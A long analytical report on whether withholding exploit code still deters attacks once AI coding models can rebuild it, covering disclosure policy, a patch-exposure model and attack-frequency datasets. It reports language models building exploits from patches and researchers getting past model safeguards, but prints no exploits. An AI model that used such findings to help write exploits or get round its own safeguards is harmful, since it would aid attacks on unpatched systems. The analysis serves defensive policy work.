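# Does withholding working code still deter misuse once AI assistants can finish it?

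## What a dual-use release leaves out, and why

A dual-use release is a publication, program or dataset that serves legitimate work but could also help someone do harm. Researchers who publish one often leave a piece out, usually the working code. They rely on friction, which is the extra time, money or skill anyone would need to use the rest without that piece. The practice is most familiar from computer security, but cryptographers, biologists and AI researchers have their own versions of it. It developed when only a skilled person could write the missing code. AI models now write code well, so it is no longer obvious that leaving the code out achieves anything.

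On 16 April 2025, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum announced a flaw in the Erlang/OTP SSH server, a remote-login program, that could let a stranger take over a machine. The next day the security firm Horizon3 posted that it had built an exploit and that this had been "surprisingly easy", but it did not release the code. Another firm, Platform Security, published an exploit that same day, made with the help of ChatGPT and the coding tool Cursor, according to Tenable's *CVE-2025-32433*. Claburn (2025) reported in *Today's LLMs craft exploits from patches at lightning speed* that Matthew Keeley, who made it, took the idea from Horizon3's post and needed an afternoon. Horizon3's decision to withhold its code therefore delayed a public exploit by a day at most. But Keeley tests security for a living, so this case doesn't show how someone without that background would have fared.

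### One bug, from discovery to fix

Suppose a researcher finds that a certain damaged picture crashes a software library that many photo apps use to open pictures. The mistake in the library is the flaw, or vulnerability. The damaged picture is a proof of concept (PoC), which is code or an input that shows the flaw is real, often only by crashing the program. An exploit is code that uses the flaw to gain something. Here it might be a picture that gives its sender control of the phone that opens it.

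An attacker who can crash a program still has work to do before controlling it. But in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) count the proof of concept (PoC) among the hardest steps toward control, since whoever has one has located the flaw and can trigger it at will. Security writers use "PoC" and "exploit" loosely, and many reports on the Erlang flaw use "PoC" to mean a program that takes control of a server.

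The researcher now writes privately to the library's maintainer, and they agree to publish nothing until there is a fix or a set date arrives. This is called coordinated disclosure, and the agreed period of secrecy is the embargo. Maintainers who have followed OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* will already have a channel for reports, a private place to develop the fix, and a list of outsiders to tell about the flaw early.

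On day 47 the maintainer publishes a patch, a change to the program that removes the flaw. The maintainer also publishes an advisory, a public notice that describes the flaw and lists the affected versions. One real advisory, CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Erlang/OTP SSH Servers* (2025), gives a severity score of 10 out of 10, lists the versions at risk, advises users to update at once, and warns that an exploit is already public.

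From day 47 the flaw is an N-day, which means the public knows about it and a fix exists, but it is still present on every phone that has not installed the fix. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and reaching users. Willis (2025), of Google's flaw-hunting team Project Zero, pointed out that part of this gap comes before users can do anything, because the makers of the photo apps must first build the repaired library into their products. Even at Mozilla's Firefox, a fast-moving project whose browser updates itself, the fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied took a median of 19 days to go from the public source code to release. During that time, anyone can compare the old code with the new and see where the flaw was.

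So the researcher has a reason to hold back the proof-of-concept (PoC) code even after the patch is out. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, a guide from a long-established coordinator of vulnerability reports, states that the purpose of withholding PoC code or technical details is to slow exploit development long enough for a fix to be developed and deployed. This is a modest aim, because the withheld material only has to stay secret until the fix is deployed. In fields where nobody can issue a patch, an omission has to hold for years or permanently, and a delay of a few weeks would count as a failure.

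### The kinds of omission

The simplest omission is to publish no code. Readers learn what a program does and how well it did, but anyone who wants it has to write it, including working out the many small engineering decisions that articles leave out. Code is not always left out on purpose, though. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) audited 54 papers that each present an AI agent able to attack computer systems autonomously. Twenty-one came with public source code, and another six included the agent's offensive prompts but not its code. In only four, the researchers gave security as their reason for withholding the code or restricting access to it. In the remaining 23, they did not mention availability, so a reader cannot tell whether the code is missing out of precaution or neglect. Deliberate omission is rarer in this area of research than the amount of missing code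 suggests. New ethics rules at six security conferences may not change this much, because only USENIX Security requires mitigations from every author, and it accepts a list of unmitigated risks instead.

Pseudocode gives more away. It sets out the steps of a program in a notation that people can read but computers can't run. Readers still have to choose a language, settle the data formats and get the program working, which is close to what people now use coding models for. *Paper2Code* (2025), which presents a system that turns machine-learning papers into code, acknowledges in its ethics statement that some researchers withhold implementations for security reasons and that the system could potentially rebuild them. It suggests safeguards such as content filters.

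A writer can also publish a method but leave out one step or parameter that it needs to work. A reader may be able to find a missing parameter by trial and error. A missing laboratory step may require tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and which written instructions don't fully convey, and better code can't replace that knowledge. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of how much AI models help people with little training in biology, reports aggregate results and leaves out all operational detail.

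Sometimes a release leaves out the invention itself. In March 2026 Google announced that a future quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve cryptography behind most cryptocurrencies with about a twentieth of the physical qubits, the machine's basic units, in earlier estimates. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) explained that Google was publishing the resources the attack would need but not the circuits, the sequences of operations that carry it out. Google instead offered a zero-knowledge proof, which lets outsiders check a claim without seeing what makes it true, so anyone who wanted the circuits had to reinvent them.

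Google withheld an improvement that Gidney had found, and two months later André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, published circuits of similar efficiency. Gidney (2026) writes in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that the key ideas were already in papers Google had published earlier. Gidney had not expected the secret to last the year, and credits the rediscovery to Schrottenloher's reading, without mentioning AI. Google's schedule for moving to cryptography that resists such attacks runs to 2029, so the omission covered two months of a move that takes about three years.

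Deliberately broken code leaves the reader much less to do. Some exploit writers publish a program with a small fault planted in it so that it will not run. This stops people who only know how to run other people's tools, but an experienced programmer can find and repair the fault. Coding assistants routinely find such faults too, so this is probably the first kind of omission to lose its effect. Fake code is different because it contains no exploit to repair. VulnCheck, a company that collects and tests exploits, reports in *death by 20k pocs* that fake AI-written PoCs have become common for prominent flaws. Its team most often rejects a supposed PoC on the code-sharing site GitHub because the files contain no exploit code at all.

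Other researchers publish their code but withhold what it runs on or produces, such as data or a model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves). *Fool's Gold* (2026), which studies how to defend downloadable AI models against people who strip out their safety training, releases the code for training and simulated attacks but not the training texts or the resulting models. The researchers state that the public code alone will not reproduce them. A reader would need to supply data and computing power more than programming. Withholding output can be a weaker barrier. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026), which tests coding agents on deliberately vulnerable practice systems, releases the test program but withholds the full logs to avoid handing out a collection of working attacks. Someone with the same program, the same practice systems and a capable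 model could presumably generate their own logs.

When a release delays code, readers must either supply the missing piece themselves or wait until it is published. Project Zero long gave software makers 90 days to fix a flaw and, if they met the deadline, withheld the details for 30 days after the fix. In an example from Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a flaw fixed on day 47 stayed without public details until day 77. The team dropped the extra 30 days on 13 November 2026. Silvanovich (2026) argued in *Policy and Disclosure* that attackers with language models can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so the delay protects little and creates "a false sense of secrecy".

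The team now publishes details 90 days after its report, whether or not a fix exists. The wait will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Details of the picture library flaw would come out later than before under the 90-day rule, but 17 days before the patch under the 30-day rule. Silvanovich still sees some short-term benefit in secrecy before a fix exists, when attackers have no patch to read.

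Three days later the AI company Anthropic, which also reports flaws that its models find, made a more limited change. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time allowed for a fix from 90 days to 30 or 45, depending on severity, but keeps a delay between a patch and the full technical details, shortened from 45 days to 30. Both organisations think AI has sped attackers up. They disagree about whether withholding details after a patch is still useful, which is a large part of this report's question.

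Gated code is complete but available only to people who pass a check. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), a study of malicious add-ons for AI agents, publishes its detection tools but restricts the malicious samples to applicants who show an institutional affiliation and a verifiable email address, describe their purpose and promise not to share the files. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) recommend such controls for the attacking parts of research systems in general. For anyone who fails the check, gated code is equivalent to unreleased code, and a model able to write the program from its description would let them bypass either restriction.

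### The argument that AI has removed the obstacle

The claim that these omissions have stopped working can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. Withheld code stopped mainly people who could not write it themselves.
2. AI can write it from what is still published.
3. Those people can get a model to do so.
4. They lack nothing else that matters.

Therefore withholding code no longer deters misuse.

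The premises must all hold for the same people and the same release. If the evidence for the second comes from the strongest existing model, and the evidence for the third is that a much weaker model is available, the argument hasn't shown that any particular person can get past the obstacle. The conclusion also applies only to code, so data, materials and credentials need separate arguments.

Premise 1 is a claim about the past, and it could understate or overstate how much withholding code deterred attacks. Skilled attackers may also have waited for public code because they preferred not to spend time writing their own, in which case withholding had a larger effect than the premise claims. Or attacks may have been just as frequent without public code, in which case withholding never deterred much and there was little benefit for AI to take away.

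Tests in which a model fails to produce the missing piece from what the publisher left public would count against premise 2. The Erlang case supports the premise less than it seems to, since Keeley told Claburn that the AI model would not have come close without the patch to compare against. A later report, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026), goes further. It relays a developer's account of using AI agents to find an exploit from a rough idea of the flaw, an approach that would have worked before the patch was public. This is one person's experience, and presumably a skilled person's. If it proved typical, a publisher would have to hide the fact that a flaw exists.

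Premise 3 fails if models refuse such requests, if providers catch and exclude the people who make them, or if the models that remain are not good enough. Xiao and colleagues found that Anthropic's public models could build exploits, but they ran them with the safeguards switched off, so their result is very little evidence about whether people can get that help in practice. But in nine of the 54 papers Happe and Cito examined, researchers had got round a model's safeguards, and in three more they had picked a model with weaker ones. Much depends on how far the best models are ahead of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision.

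Premise 4 would be doubtful if people with a capable model, or even with finished code, still failed at the whole task. An attacker with a working exploit still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, and Xiao and colleagues list each of these as taking further time and resources. Laboratory work also requires materials and practical skill. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the other tools they already have. A large uplift in writing the code, with little or none in the complete task, would refute premise 4 but not premise 2.

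## How a missing piece could prevent harm

The argument's conclusion that withholding code no longer "deters" misuse combines three effects. A missing piece can discourage people who could write it but decide it isn't worth the work, screen out people who can't write it, and delay people who are able and determined. AI may weaken each effect by a different amount, and different fields rely on different effects.

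### Discouraging, screening and delaying

Skilled attackers avoid work when they can. *How Professional Hackers Understand Protected Code while Performing Attack Tasks* (2017) found that professionals keep weighing effort against the chance of success, and build a new tool only when they can't adapt an old one and have no other way in. Criminals seem to avoid work too. According to *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018), the exploit kits sold on black markets drove millions of attacks but typically held three or four exploits each, and attackers reused the same exploits for almost two years before replacing them at scale. Many people who could write an exploit for a given flaw therefore probably never try. Some of them attack through a different flaw instead, so discouraging them moves the harm rather than preventing it.

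Discouragement can also backfire. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. One type is the attention hazard, where drawing attention to a potent idea raises the risk, even if the idea is already public. Bostrom adds that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the secret is valuable. Horizon3's post had a similar effect when it gave Keeley the idea for the Erlang exploit.

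Whether withholding a piece screens someone out depends on whether they can supply it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Releasing finished exploit code extends the zone down to "script kiddies", who only run other people's tools. The most capable readers gain little from the code if they have the paper, since they can work out the code themselves.

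Screening out unskilled attackers can fail if a single skilled person shares an exploit. *Attributing Hacks* (2016), a study of attacks on websites, describes how skilled hackers keep an exploit to themselves while vulnerable sites are plentiful, then sell or publish it, after which script kiddies cause a second wave of infections. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, illustrates the problem with a pit hidden under leaves. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but if that person tells others where it is, they will walk around it. Once somebody posts an exploit, screening has only delayed the thousands of people it had kept out. Tacit knowledge is harder to share this way.

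A delay is only useful if something improves in the meantime. Xiao and colleagues point to industrial control systems, medical devices and household gadgets, whose owners often can't install a patch until scheduled maintenance or until the manufacturer supplies one. If a hospital scanner will stay unpatched for a year, delaying the exploit by a month still leaves the scanner at risk for eleven months.

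### Comparing publication with withholding

To judge an omission, one has to compare two worlds that differ only in whether the researcher published the missing piece:

benefit of withholding = attacks if published − attacks if withheld

The same AI has to be available in both worlds, to attackers and defenders alike. It is tempting to compare attacks on withheld code before AI with attacks on withheld code now, but that measures what AI has done to security in general. These invented numbers show how far apart the two comparisons can be:

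| | Attacks if published | Attacks if withheld | Benefit of withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| With AI, first possibility | 155 | 150 | 5 |
| With AI, second possibility | 300 | 150 | 150 |

In both AI rows, attacks with the code withheld have risen from 20 to 150. Withholding has become nearly useless in the first row, but it prevents more attacks than before in the second.

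The second possibility is plausible because AI can also make published code more useful. A model might adapt a finished exploit to other versions of a program, or guide a beginner through running it. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, AI lowers both edges of the Goldilocks zone. The upper edge falls because more people can produce the missing piece themselves, and the lower edge falls because more people can use the piece if they are given it. Since there are more unskilled people than skilled ones, the zone could end up holding more people than before.

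Evidence that AI can complete an attack without the published code shows that withholding code doesn't stop every attack. It doesn't show how much faster or more often the same AI would succeed with the code. In the Firefox tests by Xiao and colleagues, Anthropic's strongest model built working exploits for 8 of 18 patches, which is alarming for anyone who relied on the code being hard to write. But published exploits would have covered the other ten patches and saved the hours the model spent on the eight. To measure the benefit of withholding, an experiment would give two groups the same model and only one group the withheld code.

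How much withholding helps also depends on whether one firm does it or all of them do. Horizon3's choice alone made a difference of a day at most, but the delay might have been longer if every firm had withheld its Erlang exploit. Shevlane and Dafoe prefer to judge the general policy. They want researchers to disregard the excuse that someone else will publish anyway and ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt. They also count the chance that attackers will discover the knowledge for themselves, which they call counterfactual possession. By this reasoning, withholding helps less when an attacker rebuilds the exploit with a private model. A second researcher who uses AI to rebuild and publish it, however, is someone the policy is meant to govern. AI makes both more likely, and a publisher can't do much about either.

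Publishing an exploit can also help defenders, who can use it to check their own systems. *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. In the military case, disclosure helps attackers but not defenders, so secrecy makes sense. The open-source case is the reverse. Where both sides gain a lot, there is a real trade-off, and where the information is effectively public already, neither side gains much. A model that can easily rebuild missing code moves a release toward this last case. Withholding the code then prevents less harm, but publishing it also does less good, because defenders can rebuild it too. So even if withholding code fails to stop attackers, that is not, by itself, a reason to publish it.

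Swire expected secrecy to work poorly in much of computer security, because attackers can easily probe the same software repeatedly and learn from each failure. The security writer Shostack objected that attackers need only enough information to build on, not all of it. Swire replied that, if so, there was less reason to withhold information. Coding models strengthen both points, because they make repeated attempts easier and reduce how much information attackers need.

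### How much a delay is worth

In a simple model, the value of a delay depends on how fast people patch. Suppose a fix comes out on day 0, and the share of systems still without it after t days is exp(−t/τ). A larger τ (tau) means slower patching, and about 37% of systems are still vulnerable after τ days. Suppose also that attackers who have an exploit hit each unpatched system at a steady rate. Total exposure is then the area under the curve from the day they get the exploit. That area is τ if they have it on day 0, and τ × exp(−d/τ) if withholding the code delays them by d days. The delay therefore leaves a fraction exp(−d/τ) of the original exposure.

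The values of τ in the first two rows below are invented. The third comes from *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022), which models patching with the same curve. The paper sets τ at 144 days because, for about half of all vulnerabilities, users had installed half of the patches within about 100 days.

| Speed of patching | Exposure left by a one-hour delay | By a one-day delay | By a 30-day delay |
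|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 2 days | 98% | 61% | almost none |
| τ = 10 days | over 99% | 90% | 5% |
| τ = 144 days | over 99% | over 99% | 81% |

In the middle row, when an exploit took an expert a month, withholding it removed 95% of the exposure. If AI cuts the month to a day, withholding removes about 10%, and if AI cuts it to an hour, less than 1%. Attackers still have to do something extra in each case, but withholding the exploit has lost nearly all of its value.

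Only the ratio of d to τ matters, so faster patching can make up for a shorter delay. At τ = 2 days, a one-day delay removes 39% of the exposure. It would remove 95%, as a month's delay did at τ = 10 days, only if τ were about eight hours. Few users patch that fast. According to Xiao and colleagues, Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic update service, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a fleet's devices and forces a reboot only on day 11. Even if every device installed the patch the moment it was offered, τ would be about three days. Organisations that patch by hand are slower, and getting slower. Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches found that the median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 the year before, according to CyberScoop. Abbasi (2026), whose employer supplied patching data for the study, writes in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that defenders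 are falling behind even though they are working harder than ever.

If τ was really 144 days, as in the bottom row of the table, a month's delay never removed more than about a fifth of the exposure. Withholding code would then have been a modest protection even when experts had to write every exploit by hand, and AI would have had less protection to remove.

The model's weakest assumption is that the curve is exponential. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) found that the time a flaw stays exploitable has a heavy tail, so some systems remain open far longer than an exponential curve predicts. Verizon's figures also suggest a long tail, since organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those that attackers are known to use. Suppose that 90% of systems patch with τ = 10 days and the other 10% with τ = 365 days. The slower 10%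 would account for most of the total exposure, so a 30-day delay would still leave about 75% of it, compared with the 5% that the simple model gives for τ = 10.

That figure assumes that attackers keep going at a steady rate for years. If they instead sweep the internet once, on the day they get the exploit, they find about 14% of systems still vulnerable after a 30-day delay. (With a single exponential curve, both assumptions give the same answer.) The value of a delay therefore depends on whether attackers return for the systems that are still vulnerable, which can't be determined from the patching data.

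For open-source software, attackers can also start before users do, since nobody can install an unreleased fix. Adding Firefox's median wait of 19 days to the model with τ = 10 days gives 29 days of exposure. A one-day delay removes one of those days, leaving about 97% of the exposure, compared with 90% when counting exposure from release.

The model also treats τ as fixed, though publishing the code may make defenders act faster. According to an LSE summary of *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, attacks on fully disclosed flaws started and ended sooner, but the total number of attacks was about the same. If publishing the code shortens τ, the model overstates the benefit of withholding it.

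### Harm that no patch removes

Shevlane and Dafoe warn against applying the habits of software security to fields where flaws are hard to fix. Some viruses, for example, are very hard to vaccinate against. In 2003 the researcher Matt Blaze published a way to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was for each building to stop using master-keyed locks. In such cases τ is very long or infinite, and exp(−d/τ) stays close to 1 for any delay a publisher could hope for.

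When all the targets are still there after a delay, the delay averts only the harm that would have happened while it lasted. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that publishing a method would lead to two incidents a year indefinitely. Withholding a step that takes others six months to work out would avert one incident, leaving 19 over ten years instead of 20. By contrast, with patchable software at τ = 10 days, a one-month delay averted 95% of the total harm because most of the targets disappeared during that month.

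The averted incident still counts, and six months could matter a great deal if someone is close to finishing a vaccine. But a researcher who withholds a step in such a field is mostly relying on screening, or on discouraging people for good. Bostrom's distinction between data hazards and idea hazards helps show when withholding could work. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea whose details a "suitably prepared developer" can figure out. Leaving out details therefore protects mainly against data hazards. As AI helps more people fill in missing details, some data hazards become idea hazards, at least where the details are code.

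### When the missing piece gets cheaper

Delay concerns people who will eventually get the missing piece. To see what happens to discouraging and screening, suppose 1,000 people would use a certain exploit if it were free. Fifty of them have the skill to write it, which takes weeks of work worth $20,000, and nobody can hire help. Whatever their skill, one in ten expects to gain more than $20,000 from an attack, and four in ten expect more than $1,000. All of these numbers are invented except the $1,000. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that each successful attack on Firefox using an open-weight model cost roughly that much in computing, after over $100,000 had been spent on preparation and testing.

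| Situation | People who attack |
|---|---|
| The researcher publishes the code | 1,000 |
| Code withheld, experts must write it | 5 |
| Code withheld, AI writes it for $1,000 but only skilled people can direct it | 20 |
| Code withheld, AI writes it for $1,000 for anyone | 400 |

Before AI, screening removed 950 of 1,000 people and discouragement removed 45 of the remaining 50, leaving 5 attackers. If anyone can use the AI, screening no longer removes anyone and the number of attackers rises to 400, though the price still discourages 600 people who would have used free code. If the AI needs a skilled operator, the number rises only to 20. Premise 3 of the argument is about the gap between 20 and 400, and a test that measures only the price of an exploit can't distinguish the two situations.

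The 600 may not stay discouraged for long, because any of the 400 might post the exploit. If each person who has it is 1% likely to post it, the chance that at least one does is about 5% with five people, 18% with 20 and 98% with 400. When exploits are easier to finish, more people get past the screen, and it becomes very likely that one of them will post the exploit for everyone else. The missing piece then only delays misuse, as before.

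Cheaper exploits also make new targets profitable. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, model the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit. Suppose a program has 10,000 users and an attacker expects to make a dollar from each. If the exploit costs $20,000, the attacker loses $10,000, but if the cost falls to $1,000, the attacker earns $9,000. Makers of obscure software may have relied on high exploit costs to deter attackers without deciding to. Occasional failures by the AI don't restore that deterrent. Carlini and colleagues note that an attacker whose exploits fail 10% of the time loses only 10% of the potential value.

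Counting attackers is a flawed way to measure harm because they aren't equally dangerous. One organised gang could do more harm than the other 399 people combined, and if that gang was among the original five, withholding the code never stopped it. Shevlane and Dafoe caution against the opposite mistake of looking only at the most capable actors, whom publication affects least. The harm an omission used to prevent depends on how many attacks came from people who waited for public code.

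## What withheld exploits achieved before AI could write them

Nobody counted the attackers who were waiting for public code, so the surviving evidence is indirect. It consists of records of which flaws were attacked, when the attacks began, and whether anyone had published an exploit by then. This evidence bears on a debate about publishing exploits that is much older than AI coding tools.

### From secrecy to deadlines

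In the 1980s, people who found a flaw usually told the software's maker and nobody else. The maker had little reason to hurry, since customers who didn't know about a flaw couldn't demand a fix. From 1993, the mailing list Bugtraq gave researchers a place to post full details immediately, often including exploit code. Supporters of this practice, called full disclosure, said that it forced makers to act and let users defend themselves before a patch existed. They also doubted that secrecy worked. In an LSE article, the business-school professors Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham give some of the reasons for this doubt: a secret is hard to keep once anyone else knows it, nobody can reliably tell which recipients are trustworthy, and some attackers may have found the flaw already.

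Opponents of full disclosure blamed it for worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. In 2001 Scott Culp, of Microsoft's security response centre, argued that researchers had helped people write recent worms by publishing exploit code. He asked researchers to describe flaws without including such code.

The two sides largely settled on coordinated disclosure with a deadline. CERT/CC adopted a limit of 45 days in 2000, and Project Zero opened in 2014 with a limit of 90. A deadline gives the vendor time to fix the flaw first but keeps the threat of publication that advocates of full disclosure relied on.

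This left open what to do about exploits. The Cyentia Institute's *I once called vuln researchers NVPs are they MVPs instead* separates two disputes. The older one was mainly about getting software makers to fix their code, and the institute thinks disclosure now works much as it should. The newer one is about releasing exploits, especially before a patch is out.

Metasploit is a free collection of ready-made exploits with a common interface, so its users don't have to understand each exploit to run it. According to Rapid7's *Metasploit Hits 1000 Exploits* (2012), the first version had 11 exploits in October 2003, the second had 18 six months later, and the total passed 1,000 in December 2012. Defenders can use such exploits to check their own systems, and simpler code is useful to them too. JKU's *Vulnerability Finding and PoCs*, a post from an Austrian university, argues that a proof of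 concept makes it easy to test whether a flaw is still present.

### Attacks on flaws with and without public code

Flaws without public exploit code suffered fewer attacks than flaws with it, as we would expect if withholding code prevented attacks. The evidence comes from three datasets that match the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of software flaws, against collections of published exploits and alarms from sensors that monitor networks for known attacks. Two are from papers by Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, who built a system for predicting attacks: *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) and *Improving vulnerability remediation through better exploit prediction* (2020). The third is from the seventh volume of *Prioritization to Prediction*, by Kenna Security, a company that helps firms decide what to patch first. The percentages below are calculated from the published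 counts.

| Dataset | Flaws covered | Share with public code | Attacked, with public code | Attacked, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and colleagues, 2019 | 25,159, from 2016 to 2018 | 9% | 17% | 2% |
| Jacobs and colleagues, 2020 | about 76,000, from 2009 to 2018 | 13% | 22% | 3% |
| Kenna Security | 59,695, from 2017 to 2020 | 6.5% | 20% | 3% |

Flaws with public code were about seven or eight times as likely to be attacked. Even so, roughly four in five of them had no recorded attack, so withholding their code would not have prevented any attack that the sensors detected. Similarly, the security firm Mandiant later found that 72% of the flaws disclosed in 2023 with at least one public PoC or exploit were not known to have been attacked, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*.

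Attackers also managed without public code quite often. Between a third and a half of the attacked flaws in the table had any, depending on the dataset. For the others, attackers must have written, bought or stolen an exploit, or attacked a flaw that needs no special code. (Kenna gives SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into an ordinary web form, as an example of such a flaw.)

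Kenna Security found that, among flaws that were attacked, those with public code drew nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, across six times as many organisations. About a third of the attacked flaws had public code, so that third accounted for roughly nine-tenths of all the activity. The 15-fold difference rose to nearly 30-fold when Kenna looked only at flaws that let an attacker run code on a machine remotely. That restriction excluded most of the flaws that need no exploit.

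Metasploit, the best-known collection of finished exploits, shows the same split. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) examined attacks that sensors recorded over 30 days in December 2022. Attackers tried to exploit 60.5% of the flaws that Metasploit covered, a high rate given that most flaws are never attacked. But those flaws made up only 14.9% of the nearly 8,000 attacked that month. So many attacks did not rely on Metasploit, though some of them will have used code published elsewhere. By 2022 far more exploits were appearing on GitHub (1,591 that year) than in Metasploit (94).

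Mitra and Ransbotham's 2015 paper, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, uses 2.4 billion alerts recorded in 2006 and 2007 by sensors at 960 firms. It compares flaws that became public through full disclosure with flaws that went through limited disclosure, another name for coordinated disclosure. Separate statistical models covered the spread of attacks from firm to firm, the risk that a firm would suffer its first attack on a given day, and the number of attacks. Full disclosure made attacks start earlier, spread faster and reach more firms, but did not change their total number. The effect was larger in periods when many flaws came out at once. Mitra and Ransbotham interpret this as a sign that attackers pick the moments when defenders are busy.

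An earlier version of the work, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013), found that immediate disclosure "slightly" increased the number of firms reached and slightly reduced attacks overall. These effects are modest beside Kenna's factor of 15, but Kenna measured something different. Mitra and Ransbotham compared ways of announcing a flaw, and a fully disclosed flaw did not necessarily come with working code.

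They also differ on whether publication helps defenders. Mitra and Ransbotham infer that it does, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws ended sooner, presumably once countermeasures had made the attacks useless. Kenna Security found the opposite for exploits published before the patch. Firms took 63 days on average to fix those flaws, compared with 53 when the patch came first. But Kenna counted from the day the flaw entered the public catalogue, so some of the ten-day difference may be time firms spent waiting for the maker to release a patch.

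### Why public code gets too much credit

The attractiveness of a flaw confounds all these comparisons, because it can lead to both published code and attacks even if neither affects the other. A flaw in a popular server that is easy to reach from the internet attracts researchers, who publish code for it, and attackers, who would have gone after it even without the code.

A hypothetical example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose publishing code has no effect on attacks. Of 1,000 flaws, 100 are attractive to attackers, who target half of them. They target 2% of the other 900. Researchers publish code for 80 of the attractive flaws and 50 of the others.

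| | Flaws | Attacked | Share attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code public | 130 | 41 | 32% |
| No public code | 870 | 27 | 3% |

Attacks are ten times as common on flaws with public code as on flaws without it. This gap is larger than in any of the real datasets, even though publishing the code caused none of it.

The usual remedy is to compare flaws that are alike in other respects. Jacobs and colleagues did this in 2019 with a regression, a statistical model that estimates the contribution of each factor while holding the others fixed. The factors included the software's maker, the type of flaw and the number of references in the flaw's catalogue entry. Published PoC code multiplied the odds of an attack within a year by about 4.5 (a log-odds increase of 1.50). A weaponised exploit (one built into Metasploit or a similar tool) multiplied them by about 7.4 (a log-odds increase of 2.00). For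 a flaw that otherwise had a 2% chance of attack, PoC code raises the chance to about 8%, a weaponised exploit to 13%, and both together to 40%.

Before any adjustment, PoC code was associated with odds about eight times as high, so the adjustment removed almost half of the gap, partly because the model counts weaponised exploits separately. Being a Microsoft product mattered more than either kind of code, multiplying the odds by more than 11. That is hard to explain except by how many people use Microsoft's software. Popularity also varies a lot among one company's products, so a better measure of attractiveness would presumably shrink the estimates for code further.

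Jacobs and colleagues suggest that their model can show how much releasing a proof-of-concept exploit would raise the chance of attack. For BlueKeep, a flaw in Windows' remote-access software, they calculate a 95% chance of attack within a year. Removing the two terms for exploit code from their formula gives 37%. The formula only describes which flaws tend to come under attack, and it would give the same two numbers even if attackers never looked at published code, so the difference can't be taken as the harm done by publication.

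The sensors add another distortion because most detect only attacks for which someone has written a signature, a description of what the attack looks like on the network. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their 2023 paper. Signatures are presumably easier to write when an exploit is available, so attacks on flaws without public code are probably the most likely to go undetected. The sensors also log failed attempts along with successful ones, and they can't distinguish criminals from researchers testing new exploits, though Jacobs and colleagues doubt that researchers account for much of the traffic.

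Sometimes an attack comes first and prompts researchers to publish exploit code. Kenna Security found that attack activity ran an average of 98 days earlier when exploit code came out before the patch. Its previous volume had put the shift at 47 days, in what Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?* (2020) describes as an analysis of 473 attacked flaws. Kenna cautions against giving either number much weight, because the gap widens as the observation period lengthens. But it also says that it "ruled out all other hypotheses" for the shift, though it had tested only two, that early code makes firms patch sooner and that it makes them detect attacks sooner. If attackers are already using an unpatched flaw, researchers have good reason to study the attack and publish what they find, which alone would make early code and early attacks tend to occur together.

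I would still be surprised if confounding explained all of a factor of 15 or 30.

Public code ends up inside attack tools, which makes attacking at scale easier, and mass attackers have reason to use it however popular the target is. But the true effect must be smaller than the raw ratios, and none of these studies can show by how much.

### Slammer and WannaCry

Following a single flaw before and after its exploit became public avoids part of the problem, since the flaw is equally attractive to attackers throughout. This is possible for the flaws behind two famous worms, though the two cases support different conclusions.

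The Slammer worm, which spread through Microsoft's database software in January 2003, is a standard example of the danger of sample code. Its author is generally said to have worked from code that David Litchfield, who found the flaw, had shown at a conference the previous summer. But Slammer is better evidence of slow patching than of what withholding code could have achieved. Microsoft had released a patch six months before the worm spread, and delaying the sample by 30 days would have made no difference. Withholding it for good might not have either, because the security researcher Gunter Ollmann later described the flaw as fairly simple, and a competent author could probably have written the worm without a sample.

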